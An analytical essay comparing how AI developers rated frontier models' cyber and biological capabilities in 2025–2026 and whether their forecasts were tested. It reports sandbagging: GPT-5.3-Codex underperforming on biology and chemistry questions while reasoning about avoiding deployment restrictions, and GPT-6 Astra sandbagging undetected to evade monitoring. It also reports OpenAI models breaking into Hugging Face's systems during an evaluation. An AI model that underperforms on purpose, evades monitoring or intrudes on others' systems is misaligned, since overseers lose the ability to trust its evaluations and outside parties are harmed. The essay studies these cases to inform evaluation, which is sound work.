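There is no new cyber threshold in Anthropic's log of these revisions, though the entry on the February rewrite is brief. The company's best-known cyber decision of the year was to withhold a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, from most customers because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The decision fits Anthropic's case-by-case approach to cyber in 2025. A count of thresholds crossed would miss much of what happened in cyber, since this restriction was a stronger response than many formal ratings have led to.

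Google DeepMind issues an alert when a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level, so its alerts are also forecasts. By the end of 2025, neither its cyber alert nor its CBRN alert had been followed by confirmation that a model had reached the level. That does not make the alerts mistakes, because waiting for certainty would make the warning too late.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a "tracked" level to its framework for CBRN but not for cyber. This made the framework more sensitive to changes in biology than in cyber, even though its first alert had been for cyber.

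### Catching up, then overtaking

OpenAI's cyber ratings caught up with its biology ratings and then passed them. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, the first such rating, and below High in cyber. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in both on 5 February 2026. By 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, cyber had reached Critical and biology was still at High.

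Scores on biological tests rose slowly early in that period. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that every model it compared still scored below the experts' consensus at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the experts' consensus of 80% only if its refusals counted as correct answers. A newer test used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own laboratory work, with three questions on each about why an experiment had failed. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher on this test than earlier models.

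Outsiders saw the same pattern in the autumn. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls the model highly capable but describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct jump. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's results and found that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on the tests for Critical. He thought the models probably didn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't confident.

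Mowshowitz also worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that it sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Neither result shows that sandbagging lowered the scores behind any rating. But flat scores on a biology test are now weaker evidence that models haven't become more capable than they were in 2025. A successful break-in to a browser isn't open to the same doubt, because a model can't fake one.

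Critical capability, like High capability, is harder to demonstrate in biology than in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a separate set of tests for Critical biological capability, but these can only be proxies for the capability itself.

This probably affects the size of cyber's lead over biology more than whether there is one. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra almost always did. SecureBio found no comparable jump in biology between earlier models and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's ratings and the outside tests both show that cyber capability rose much faster than biological capability in 2026.

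### Whether anything tested the forecasts

A forecast with no deadline is easy to fulfil when models keep improving. If each new release had a 20% chance of receiving a High rating, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one of the next five would receive it, and about an 89% chance for the next ten. OpenAI releases several models a year, so "upcoming models will reach High" was likely to come true even if OpenAI had little idea when.

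Precautionary ratings made the predictions even easier to fulfil. OpenAI predicted that models would cross a threshold, then considered itself obliged to act when it could not rule out a crossing, which requires less evidence. The definition of High in cyber also differed between the prediction and the rating. The December post used wording introduced that month, but in February OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex under the April 2025 wording. The model might have met both definitions, but OpenAI published a judgement only under the April one.

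OpenAI chose the tests, set the cutoffs in private and decided whether its models had met them, so a match between its forecast and its decision is little evidence of foresight. A higher rating can serve OpenAI's interests by making its earlier prediction look prudent and its model look impressive, but it also brings delays, monitoring costs and annoyed customers. The Critical finding is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because it required OpenAI to restrict its own staff's work as well as its customers'.

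Better evidence comes from people and events that OpenAI did not control. V8's maintainers can check whether the two flaws GPT-6.2 Astra found are real. The AI Security Institute ran its own cyber range, and its results support the cyber ratings. Outside testers can also catch what a company has missed. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

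A company's forecasts would be easier to check if it tied them to a particular model and action. Anthropic made a similarly checkable promise outside biology and cyber. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, with no malicious user involved. This was the harshest check on the company's cyber judgements, and it was unplanned. OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High, so a High rating did not rule out a real attack on another company. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but those safeguards did not apply in the evaluation.
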